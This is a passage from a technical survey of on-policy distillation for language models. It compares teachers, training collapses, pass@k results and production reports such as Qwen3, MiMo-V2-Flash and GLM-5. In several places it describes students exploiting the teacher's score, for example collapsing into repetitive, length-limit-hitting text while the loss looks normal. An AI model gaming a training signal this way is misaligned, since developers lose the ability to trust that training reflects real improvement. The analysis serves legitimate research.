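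Students can also learn to exploit the measure. In one run, Liu and colleagues rewarded teacher confidence so heavily that the student turned to repetitive text. That student scored 37.1% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 46.7% for a student trained with a tenth of the reward weight.

A teacher's low confidence can be a good sign. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how a teacher splits its probability between continuing the student's reasoning and starting a correction when the prefix contains an error that it can't get past without retracting something. *PIVOT* observed the same split between "Wait" and words such as "Let" and "So". A teacher that gives "So" 95% has a higher peak probability (0.95) than one that gives "Wait" and "So" 50% each (0.50), but it is far more likely to continue the student's reasoning to the wrong answer.

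Averages over many answers still carry some information. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the teacher's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was about the same on correct and incorrect answers for roughly the first 100 tokens, then higher on the incorrect ones. But that teacher had a correct solution in its prompt, so its uncertainty may reflect a conflict between the solution and the student's text. An ordinary teacher has no such solution and may follow the student's mistake without becoming less confident.

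## Training experiments: when following the score helps or harms

A teacher can rank a student's answers well, and even complete many partial ones correctly, without making the student any better. The only way to find out whether the student improves is to train it. Most of the experiments below keep the training recipe fixed while changing the teacher, the problems or the maximum answer length, and compare the student's accuracy before and after training.

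### Teachers that help and teachers that don't

Li and colleagues trained a student, R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of the two teachers they had compared by AUROC. Training with JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between student and teacher, but training with the slightly stronger R1-Distill-7B gave no gain.

In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated both runs as part of a set of seven and found a weaker version of the same contrast. The starting divergence in the table is the reverse KL per token at the first update, approximated from the student's 16 most probable tokens.

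| Student | Teacher | Starting divergence (nats) | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 0.120 | +7.7 | 77% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | +0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (maths) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 0.263 | +22.8 | 48% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | +2.1 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | JustRL-1.5B | 0.455 | +12.0 | 71% |
| | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 0.210 | +6.3 | 20% |
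| | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | +2.8 | 16% |

The four teachers that had been through extra reinforcement learning produced gains of 6 to 23 points, and the three without it produced less than 3. Li and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these results better than Zhao and colleagues' does. They argue that a teacher must have learned something that the student has not already seen in training, and that a larger model from the same training pipeline often hasn't. Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish teachers made by further training the student itself from teachers with more parameters, but Qwen3-4B-RL-Math is more than twice the size of its student and produced the largest gain in the table.

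One result from Liu and colleagues doesn't fit. R1-Distill-32B and R1-Distill-7B come from the same pipeline, yet distilling the 32B model into the 7B model raised the smaller model's average over six benchmarks from 38.8% to 45.8%. They also trained R1-Distill-1.5B with the Skywork teacher and closed 50% of the gap on the 2024 AIME and 40% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 20% for the same two models in the table.

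Differences in the training recipes may explain part of this. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Zhao and colleagues did, with 300 updates instead of 200 and twice as many answers per update. They also used different problems and benchmarks. A teacher that looks useless in one setup might therefore look adequate with a higher learning rate and more training. The loss curves are somewhat at odds with this explanation. With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early, and in the mathematics runs it rose again, whereas it would have fallen slowly and steadily if the student had simply needed more time.

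Zhao and colleagues analyse these plateaus with a formula for very small training steps. Let $L$ be the reverse KL loss and $g$ its gradient when the student's prefixes are held fixed. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)L, \qquad \mu = \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is positive if the change in the prefixes the student visits helps lower the loss, and negative if it hinders this. If the loss plateaus with much of it still left, either $\mu$ is small or $\alpha$ is near or below −1. In the training logs, the estimate of $\mu$ fell about tenfold with the larger teachers while over 60% of the loss remained. This agrees with the weak gradients Li and colleagues saw in their failed run but, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't explain why the gradient is weak. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients before each step, so a small gradient need not mean a small step. A small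 gradient does more harm if it is small compared with the noise from sampling.

### A stronger teacher that makes the student worse

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, found teachers that harmed the student, whereas the worst teachers in the runs above only failed to help. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on 172 hard programming problems, each scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit. One teacher was the student's "future self", a copy that Ma had improved with 124 updates of reinforcement learning. The other two were a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Flash, a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model. All runs lasted ten updates.

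| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after training | Median length of student's reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 7.1 | 56,900 |
| Future self | 14.7 | 13.0 to 14.0 (three runs) | 50,600 to 54,200 |
| 27-billion-parameter model | 30.4 | 3.7 and 3.7 | 3,000 and 3,800 |
| Flash | 35.0 | 3.1 and 3.4 | 1,400 and 1,600 |

Shorter reasoning can't be the only reason the student's programs got worse. In a separate run with the 27-billion-parameter teacher, the student kept a median of 51,000 reasoning tokens, and its programs still scored worse than before training. Where reasoning did get shorter, the student may have stopped thinking before it had solved the problem. Ma gave each token some credit for later scores, which adds pressure to stop early.

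Ma then preregistered a prediction for a similar comparison in mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter student started at 47.4%. After 50 updates, it reached 55.2% when the teacher was a version of itself further trained with reinforcement learning, and 48.2% when the teacher was a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. This matched the prediction, but the winning teacher had an advantage because it had already trained on the problems used for distillation.

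The accuracy figures for a student taught by a later version of itself also don't reflect how much training that teacher needed. The student recovered about 85% of the teacher's improvement using 35 million training tokens, but the teacher had needed about 747 million. A developer who has trained such a teacher already has a model slightly better than the student will be.

### Does closeness to the student predict success?

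Ma's prediction was based on the average log probability that each candidate teacher assigns to text from the untrained student. The student's own log probabilities are the same for every teacher, so this measure ranks teachers in the same order as their average token score. The teacher with the highest average also has the smallest starting divergence from the student.

That rule worked in both of Ma's comparisons but failed in the mathematics runs of Zhao and colleagues, where the gain rose with the starting divergence for both students. JustRL-1.5B started more than three times as far from its student as R1-Distill-7B did and produced over four times the gain. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, following the rule leads to the better teacher only in the code runs, where the two divergences are almost equal.

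Closeness alone can hardly be enough, since a teacher identical to the student has zero divergence and nothing to teach. A large divergence can reflect a better way of solving problems or just a different way of writing. Reinforcement learning on the student's own starting model tends to produce the first kind of difference, and every teacher made this way in these studies helped the student. Ma has not tested a separately trained teacher that scores the student's text as highly as these teachers do, so we can't yet separate the effect of closeness from the effect of shared origin.

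Li and colleagues instead measure compatibility by the share of the 16 most probable next tokens that the two models have in common. This overlap rose from about 72% to above 91% in the successful run with JustRL-1.5B and stayed flat in the failed run.

The rise partly reflects that training worked, because a student that learns to imitate its teacher will come to favour the same tokens. The newly shared tokens cannot have changed the answers much. Shared tokens held 97–99% of both models' probability throughout, so nearly all the tokens that joined them were improbable. The important changes were among the tokens the models already shared. When Li and colleagues trained only on shared tokens, the student did almost as well as with all 16 of its own candidates. Training only on tokens that appeared on one list but not the other worked much less well.

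Overlap at the start is more useful as a warning sign. The base student Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved more with a teacher whose initial overlap was higher, even though that teacher was no better at mathematics than the other one. The two overlap curves had met by late in training, but the difference in accuracy remained. Higher overlap doesn't always mean a more accurate student, however. When Li and colleagues switched to problems from the teacher's reinforcement training, overlap was lower throughout but accuracy was higher.

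### When the strongest of four teachers did worst

Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models as teachers for the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Two were the ordinary post-trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other two were trained further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. The strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B-GRPO, reportedly produced the weakest student, while Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO produced the best.

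To explain this, they define a teacher's informativeness. Let $\bar a$ be the answer score, here the average of the token scores in an answer. Then

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\bar a \mid \text{answer correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar a \mid \text{answer wrong}].$$

Positive informativeness means that correct answers score higher on average. Informativeness stayed near zero for the two ordinary teachers, whose students improved fast at first and then levelled off. It was negative throughout for Qwen3-4B-GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO, it started negative and rose above zero at about the time its student pulled ahead.

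Informativeness and the course of training moved together in the four runs by Wang and colleagues. Their claim that informativeness "precisely predicts" the course of training seems too strong, given so few runs and a measure that changes along with the student. A developer who had measured informativeness before training would have rejected the teacher that turned out best. The measure also shares the faults of average scores. A mismatch in stop tokens penalizes only complete answers, and correct answers are more often complete, so the mismatch could push informativeness below zero even if the teacher scores the reasoning correctly. The AUROC results from Li and colleagues are another reason for doubt, because a useful and a useless teacher ranked answers about equally well.

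The size of the failure is also unclear. The paper's text describes the student of Qwen3-4B-GRPO as stuck near 2% on the 2025 AIME in runs that clipped extreme token scores. In the results table, that student scores 13.5% with clipping, and the student of Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO scores 13.7%. Their averages over seven benchmarks are 28.1% and 28.6% with clipping, and 26.7% and 28.1% without. On those figures, the stronger teacher produced a slightly worse student but was far from useless. The table has no rows for the two ordinary teachers, so it can't be used to check whether the strongest teacher came last.

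This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, whose reinforcement-trained 4-billion-parameter teacher did better than the ordinary Qwen3-4B with the same base student, but the two studies built their teachers from different models. Li and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, so neither their teacher nor the student had been through Qwen's later training. Wang and colleagues started from the finished Qwen3-4B, which already had a style of its own.

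Other runs support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues used the finished Qwen3-1.7B as the student, Qwen3-4B-GRPO became the better teacher. Its student averaged 34.4% on four competitions, against 33.4% for the student of Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO. The smaller teacher's student had caught up with its teacher, while the larger teacher's student was still 20 points behind. Something besides shared origin matters, because Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO also came from a finished model and was still the best teacher for the base student. Its smaller size may have helped. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with GRPO was a better teacher than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

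### A collapse that looked like normal training

Cui and colleagues show that the loss and average score during training can reveal little about the student's answers. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B, for 100 rounds of 256 answers each. The loss and scores settled smoothly in both runs, but the answers to AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 were very different.

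| | Correct | Cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Its teacher, Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The student that collapsed, in the Qwen3-4B run, followed its teacher's preferences much more strongly than the student in the JustRL run did. Cui and colleagues took answers from before training and compared the tenth that the teacher scored highest with the tenth it scored lowest. Training reduced the student's log probability for the low-scoring group more than for the high-scoring group, by a difference of 0.07 in the JustRL run and about 26 in the Qwen3-4B run. The preferences that the collapsed student followed included one for long, repetitive answers, which was already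 visible in the score groups before training.

They also found that the original student assigned high probability to the collapsed student's text, and took this as a sign that training had amplified existing behaviour. This evidence is weaker, because almost any language model assigns high probability to a repetition loop once it has started.

A loss curve that averages the reverse KL over tokens can look nearly perfect while the student behaves in a way its teacher almost never does. This bears directly on Thinking Machines Lab's description of the reverse KL as "unhackable". The teacher hits the length limit in 2.1% of its answers and the student in 99.4%. By the grouping inequality from the theory of the score, the reverse KL over whole answers must then be at least 3.8 nats. Spread over the student's average of 8,160 tokens, that minimum is less than 0.0005 nats per token.

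Accuracy improved during the run, so it was not purely reward hacking. On the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 29.8%. The student can get a problem right and still hit the length limit, because the automatic check accepts a correct final answer even if thousands of tokens of rambling follow it.

Mismatched stop tokens may explain much of the length, since *When EOS Tokens Disagree* found this mismatch with the same teacher and student. Cui and colleagues did not correct for it, so their run doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the teacher's scoring of the text itself. The teacher's size made hardly any difference. Averaged over four competitions, the student ended at 10.2% with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, 10.4% with Qwen3-8B and 10.5% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

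Some collapses start in the loss function. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* describes a run that went well until about step 700, when answers grew longer and filled up with "wait" and "but". By step 1,000 the student wrote almost nothing but "maybe". The loss compared the models on only 20 tokens per position, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Its gradient is

$$\sum_{v \in \text{top } 20} p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} + 1\right]\nabla \log p_S(v).$$

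The contributions from the +1 cancel exactly when summed over the full vocabulary, but not over 20 tokens. With only 20, a token's own term raises its probability only if the teacher's probability for it is more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the student's. If the student gives a token 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.40, the term pushes the token down even though the teacher's probability is higher. Training this way can therefore harm the student even if the teacher's probabilities are excellent.

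### Training only on problems the student fails

If a mistake in the prefix misleads the teacher, a student that trains mostly on its own wrong answers should benefit least. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student, Qwen3-4B as the main teacher and 904 competition problems that the student solved in at most 75% of its attempts.

"Problems the student fails" describes that set only loosely. In a sample of 800 problems from the same source, the student solved 684 every time. Of the other 116, it never solved 57 but solved 46 at least half of the time, and its average accuracy on the 116 was about 28%. Most answers in training would therefore have been wrong, but a fair number would have been correct.

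Yang and colleagues tried several ways of changing the student, from full retraining to small learned additions to its input. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they tested. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each, eight declines would give a two-sided p-value of 2/256, or 0.0078.

That figure is less secure than it looks because two of the eight were not on-policy distillation. One learned from a reward for correct answers, with no teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. Without them, there are six declines out of six (p = 0.031). In one of those six, the teacher could see the reference solution. Excluding that one too leaves five declines out of five (p = 0.063).

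Yang and colleagues excluded a ninth configuration, in which distillation followed imitation of reference solutions. Imitation had lowered accuracy and distillation restored it to the original level, which they regard as repair rather than progress. This is reasonable, but distillation did raise accuracy from its level just before that step. If it were counted as an improvement, the result would be eight declines out of nine (p = 0.039).

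The main test was the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sampling changed the untrained student's result on ten of them. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two evaluations of the same model will typically differ by about 10 points. Scores in the five main configurations fell by 6.7 to 13.3 points. Repeating one configuration with three random seeds gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. On the 2025 AIME, two of the trained students each answered one more question correctly than the untrained student.

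A sign test allows for noise of this kind, since noise alone should push the results up as often as down. But the test also assumes that the configurations are independent, and these share a student, a pool of training problems and, in most cases, the same 30 test questions, so one unlucky feature of the set-up could lower all the results. The results still make it unlikely that this recipe helped the student, but they are much weaker evidence of how much harm it did or whether the same would happen to another student.

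In a much larger control experiment, Yang and colleagues used the same software to distil Qwen2.5-1.5B into Qwen2.5-0.5B on school arithmetic, and accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2% (p = 0.00095). This rules out a simple fault in the software. But the control changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all at once. Its student was also wrong more often than right, so if wrong prefixes were enough to make distillation fail, this run should have failed too. The same applies to the base student of Wang and colleagues, which solved very little at first but improved greatly.

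The difference may come from how much each student still had to learn. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through extensive later training and solved about 90% of the sampled problems, so a few hundred more updates could easily disturb skills it already had. Weaker students still had simple things to learn, such as giving a final answer in the required form. Training Qwen3-1.7B with the same teacher on easier problems would show whether the choice of problems matters, but Yang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

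The number of different problems may matter as well as their difficulty. Wang and colleagues kept the number of answers per update fixed and got better results with many problems and one answer to each than with fewer problems and two or eight answers to each.

### Longer answers in training

Handoff tests suggest a teacher's guidance gets worse late in a long answer. If so, letting the student write longer answers during training should eventually stop helping. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, using six maximum answer lengths from about 500 to 15,000 tokens. Accuracy was best at 3,000 and 7,000. The shortest limits gave the student too few scored tokens to learn from efficiently. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable near the end, as token overlap fell sharply and the student's entropy jumped. In the 15,000-token run, high entropy appeared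 first at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning as training went on.

Liu and colleagues used the same student with the Skywork teacher.

| Maximum length in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 24.2% | 21.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| 3,000 tokens | 42.9% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 9,000 tokens | 45.8% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 37.2% |
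| 16,000 tokens | 44.2% | 33.8% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| 39,000 tokens | 43.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% | 35.1% |

They describe a significant decline at 39,000 tokens, but the averages differ by only about two points, which could be chance on a test of eight answers to each of 90 questions. Even the longest limit kept 86% of the best improvement, and the 3,000-token limit kept 94%. Before distillation, this student's answers to AIME problems averaged about 11,000 tokens in tests by Cui and colleagues, so scoring roughly the first quarter of a typical answer was enough for almost all of the improvement.

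This is what we'd expect if the teacher gives its best guidance early on, before the student has made many mistakes. But the later scores could also be accurate and still redundant, because habits learned in the first 3,000 tokens may carry over to the rest of the answer. The instability that Li and colleagues saw is stronger evidence of harm, but a longer limit also changes how many tokens enter each update and how many answers reach a natural end. Sampling 15,000-token answers but using only the scores from the first 3,000 tokens would separate these effects from the quality of the late scores.

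### More frequent solutions or new ones?

When distillation does work, the student might be learning to solve new kinds of problem, or it might be producing solutions more often that it could already find occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. From $n$ sampled answers, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate is

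$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from a student to each of 90 AIME problems, before and after distillation. They used two teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, both trained by reinforcement learning from the student's starting model. The distilled students were clearly better with one attempt, but their lead shrank with more attempts and was gone at 256. For problems that only a distilled student had solved, they sampled another 768 answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. After this, no problem remained that only a distilled student could solve. The original student had solved 73 of the 90 problems, and the distilled students had solved 65 and 63.

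Cui and colleagues point out that those totals exaggerate the original student's lead, because that student alone received extra attempts and the manual check could remove only the distilled students' solutions. The check was still necessary because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Most of the gain came from problems that the original student could already solve. Distillation with JustRL-1.5B raised the success rate on 91% of these problems, and the average gain across all of them was 23 percentage points. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, the figures were 84% and 15 points. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with larger teachers of up to 32 billion parameters. Their distilled students did better than the original student with up to about 64 attempts per problem,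 but the original had caught up by 1,024 attempts.

Convergence at large $k$ is a weaker finding than it may seem. Suppose training raises a student's success rate on a problem from 1% to 20%. The difference is 19 points with one attempt but at most 8 with 256, because the original student already succeeds 92% of the time with that many attempts. Users would notice the twentyfold improvement, but it barely changes pass@256. A problem also counts as solvable here if the student gets it right once in a thousand attempts, but such rare successes are of little use without a way to recognise the right answer.

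The choice of teachers also limits the conclusion. JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B were trained from the student model with reinforcement learning, which may mostly have made existing solutions more frequent, so they may have had no new kinds of solution to teach. The larger teachers used by Wang and colleagues are a better test, but their base student solved almost nothing at first, so much of the early gain could come from learning the format. In principle, the method can teach new kinds of solution, because a student that matched a stronger teacher after every prefix would solve whatever the teacher solves. In practice, the teacher scores only text that the student already writes. If a student finds the right approach to a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 25,600 answers spread over thousands of problems will probably never include that approach for the teacher to reward.

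## What reports on large production models show

Most of the failures described so far come from experiments with small models. Companies that release large language models now routinely include on-policy distillation in training, and their results are the best practical evidence for trusting the teacher's score.

### The Qwen3 cost comparison

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used the method for its smaller models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Each student first trained on teacher answers as a warm-up, then wrote its own answers and learned to match the outputs of a larger model, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. To measure the benefit, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student after the warm-up and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

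| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the GPU time, and the student also improved on science questions, which were not part of this training. Sampling noise can't explain the lead, because the AIME figures average 64 answers to each of 30 questions, which keeps the standard error from sampling to at most 1.1 percentage points. However, each kind of training was run only once, and the GPU hours don't include the time spent training the teacher.

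The comparison is weaker evidence about how accurate the teacher's scores are. Reinforcement learning has to discover good solutions by trial and error, whereas the teacher had already learned them. Even a teacher that misjudges many tokens could therefore give the student more information per answer than a single mark of right or wrong. A more informative control would use the same 1,800 hours to train the student further on the teacher's own answers, which requires no scoring of student text, but the Qwen team doesn't report one.

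The team also argues that distillation expanded what the student could solve, because pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each competition has 30 questions, so each rise is one more question solved.

Qwen's training history may also explain some of the disappointing results with small models. Zhao and colleagues gained less than a point when they distilled Qwen3-14B into Qwen3-4B, but both models had already gone through on-policy distillation from larger Qwen3 models. The same was true of Yang and colleagues' main student and teacher, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The 8-billion-parameter student in the table had not gone through this distillation, so it had more left to learn.

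### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen experiment with models that anyone can download. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts, with answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four answers to each.

Lu estimates that supervised training alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, which would make distillation 9 to 30 times as efficient. The higher figure includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. The Qwen report lacks this comparison, but Lu extrapolated it from a trend line without running the training. The post's reinforcement-learning result comes from the Qwen team's table.

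The post's main text lists Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but according to a footnote, Lu actually used Qwen3-8B because it performed slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, so this is another case where a closely related model did better than a larger one. Lu still based the compute estimates on the larger teacher. With a teacher a quarter of the size, the lower estimate of 9 would be about 15.

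The run needed roughly 510 prompts per step, eight times the recipe's default. Lu says much larger batches are necessary when the student gives too little probability to the text its teacher would write. Larger batches help with random noise in the scores, but not with consistent errors.

A second experiment in the post used a teacher even closer to its student. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, and the reverse KL fell almost to zero. The student needed no warm-up. Its outputs probably resembled those the teacher was trained on, since the teacher had been the same model 70 steps earlier.

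### From smaller models to merged specialists

Qwen used on-policy distillation to pass skills from large models to small ones. Since then, developers have more often used it to combine several specialists into one model. They train separate copies of a model for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. A single student then writes answers in every area, and the specialist for each area scores them.

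Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describe versions of this. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a different use, in which earlier versions of the model restore skills it lost during later training.

| Report | Teachers | What the loss compares | Reward for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Two larger models from the same family | The models' logits | None described |
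| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists, and the student itself | The sampled token | Added by default |
| *GLM-5* | Earlier checkpoints of the same model | The sampled token | Replaced by the teacher's score |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists | The full vocabulary | None in the loss |
| *Motif 3* | Specialists | The sampled token | Switched off |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | The teacher's top 32 tokens, with the rest as one group | None in the loss |

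Other developers have adopted the same approach. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It learned from nine experts, each trained with reinforcement learning for one domain and one level of reasoning effort, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the model's technical report. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. The model's developers chose on-policy distillation so that the student would get guidance after its own errors, the situation in which handoff tests raise the most doubt about the teacher.

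### What MiMo gained and lost

Xiaomi reports the student's scores before and after distillation on 12 benchmarks, along with the best teacher's score on each. On six of them, including competition mathematics, programming and tool use, the best teacher was a specialist trained with reinforcement learning. The student's improvement on these six was between 88% and 132% of its initial gap to the teacher. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, the student rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, while its teacher scored 74.2%.

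The result was much weaker on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The student rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, closing 32% of the gap to the teacher's 51.7%. BrowseComp was the only benchmark on which the best teacher came from supervised training. The weaker result fits the small-model experiments, in which teachers with additional reinforcement learning usually helped most. But web search involves long sequences of actions, so one benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the teacher or the task was responsible.

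On the remaining five benchmarks, no specialist outscored the student. Distillation should ideally leave these skills unchanged, and three of the five scores changed by less than a point. But the student's creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score on difficult prompts from the same benchmark rose from 50.0 to 54.1. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is therefore too strong.

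The student also beat its teacher on five of the six benchmarks where the teacher was a specialist trained with reinforcement learning, mostly by less than a point. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would outscore it only by chance. The gains could come from sampling noise, from what the student learned in other areas, or from the outcome reward that Xiaomi adds to the teacher's score. Xiaomi compares training with and without this reward only on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, so its contribution on other benchmarks is unknown.

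### Recovering lost skills in GLM-5

Zhipu trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning in several stages, first for reasoning and later for other goals. Because each stage can damage skills from earlier ones, Zhipu finished with on-policy distillation. The teachers were the final checkpoints of the earlier stages, and the prompts came from the teachers' own training sets. The student wrote one answer per prompt, in batches of 1,024.

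Both choices make unfamiliar prefixes less likely, because the student descends directly from its teachers and the problems are ones the teachers trained on. The section on this stage doesn't give the model's scores before and after it, but a smaller experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows how such a repair can work. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher, which raised the score to 83%. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this teacher had not been trained on the documents.

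### What developers report about instability

DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The company reports that scoring only the sampled token makes gradients noisy and often destabilizes training, so it compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Storing all these probabilities would take too much memory with more than ten teachers and over 100,000 possible tokens, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and computes the probabilities from it when needed.

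Full-vocabulary scoring removes the noise from sampling one token, but if the teacher would continue a student's mistake, the full-vocabulary score reproduces that tendency more exactly. The noise is also manageable, since Xiaomi, Zhipu and Motif 3's developers all used single-token scoring, which needs less compute, in models they released.

Those three teams describe safeguards against a mismatch between the software that writes the student's answers and the software that updates the student during training. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Xiaomi, for example, discards tokens for which the difference is too large. This check compares only the student's own probabilities, so it can't detect a poor score from the teacher.

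The infrastructure, and not only the teacher's score, can change how long a student's answers are. DeepSeek's developers point out that if an interrupted server restarts unfinished answers from scratch, short answers are more likely to survive, so the model learns to write shorter ones. They avoid this by saving every token and resuming where the answer stopped.

Some newer recipes restrict which student text the teacher scores. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a research recipe from November, excludes every answer that reaches 16,384 tokens without ending. Its developers say the teacher's scores on these cut-off answers would push the student towards text that no finished answer contains. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), on Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, describes using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher on prompts where the other teachers would push the student towards unfamiliar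 outputs. These precautions suggest that developers see limits to the teacher's guidance, though neither paper reports how often the problem arose.

### What a successful release leaves unknown

These reports show that on-policy distillation can work at large scale when developers have prepared the teachers and students for each other. Qwen's students had already trained on teacher answers, and GLM-5's teachers were earlier versions of the student. In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, the student and all of its teachers started from Qwen3.5-9B. The specialists in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), another recipe from November, also branched from a single model. Its developers warn that a student learns less easily from a teacher's guidance when the two favour different next tokens. These results don't show how well the same teachers would score a student from another company, with its own format and style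 of reasoning.

A benchmark gain also doesn't show how often the teacher's scores were wrong. Suppose a teacher scores a useful habit +1 in 60% of the times it occurs and −1 in the other 40%. The average score is +0.2, so training strengthens the habit even though 40% of the scores have the wrong sign. With a more accurate teacher, the student would improve in much the same way, but faster.

Developers rarely describe the runs they abandoned. If each variant of a recipe has a 50% chance of failing, a team that tries five independent variants has a 97% chance that at least one will work, and its technical report will describe that one. Failures are more likely to appear in papers that propose an alternative. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), for instance, reports that the standard method made Gemma4-E4B-it substantially worse at mathematics, programming and science. Researchers proposing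 an alternative have the opposite incentive, because a weak baseline makes their own method look better.

Xiaomi may already have the data to test directly how reliable its teacher scores are. Its default recipe computes both a teacher score and an outcome reward for the same student answers. Without generating any new answers, the company could publish how often the teacher scored correct answers above wrong ones on the same problem, and how this changed during training. It could do this for mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are most dependable.

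## Experiments that repair the score or filter the answers

A repair can also help show what went wrong. If researchers change one part of the training method, keep the teacher, student and problems the same, and find that the student learns better, then that part mattered. Some repairs change which of the student's tokens count, others change the formula for the score, and a few use an outcome check to decide when to follow the teacher. They all keep the same teacher, so a more knowledgeable teacher can't explain an improvement.

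### Ignoring answers that hit the length limit

Cui and colleagues tried to repair their collapsed run, in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from Qwen3-4B to write long, repetitive answers. In one attempt, they masked every answer that reached the 8,192-token limit or otherwise failed, so its tokens no longer affected the update. In another, they kept the scoring the same but started from a student that had already gone through supervised training, using a checkpoint released by Li and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on the 2023 AMC and the 2024 to 2026 AIME.

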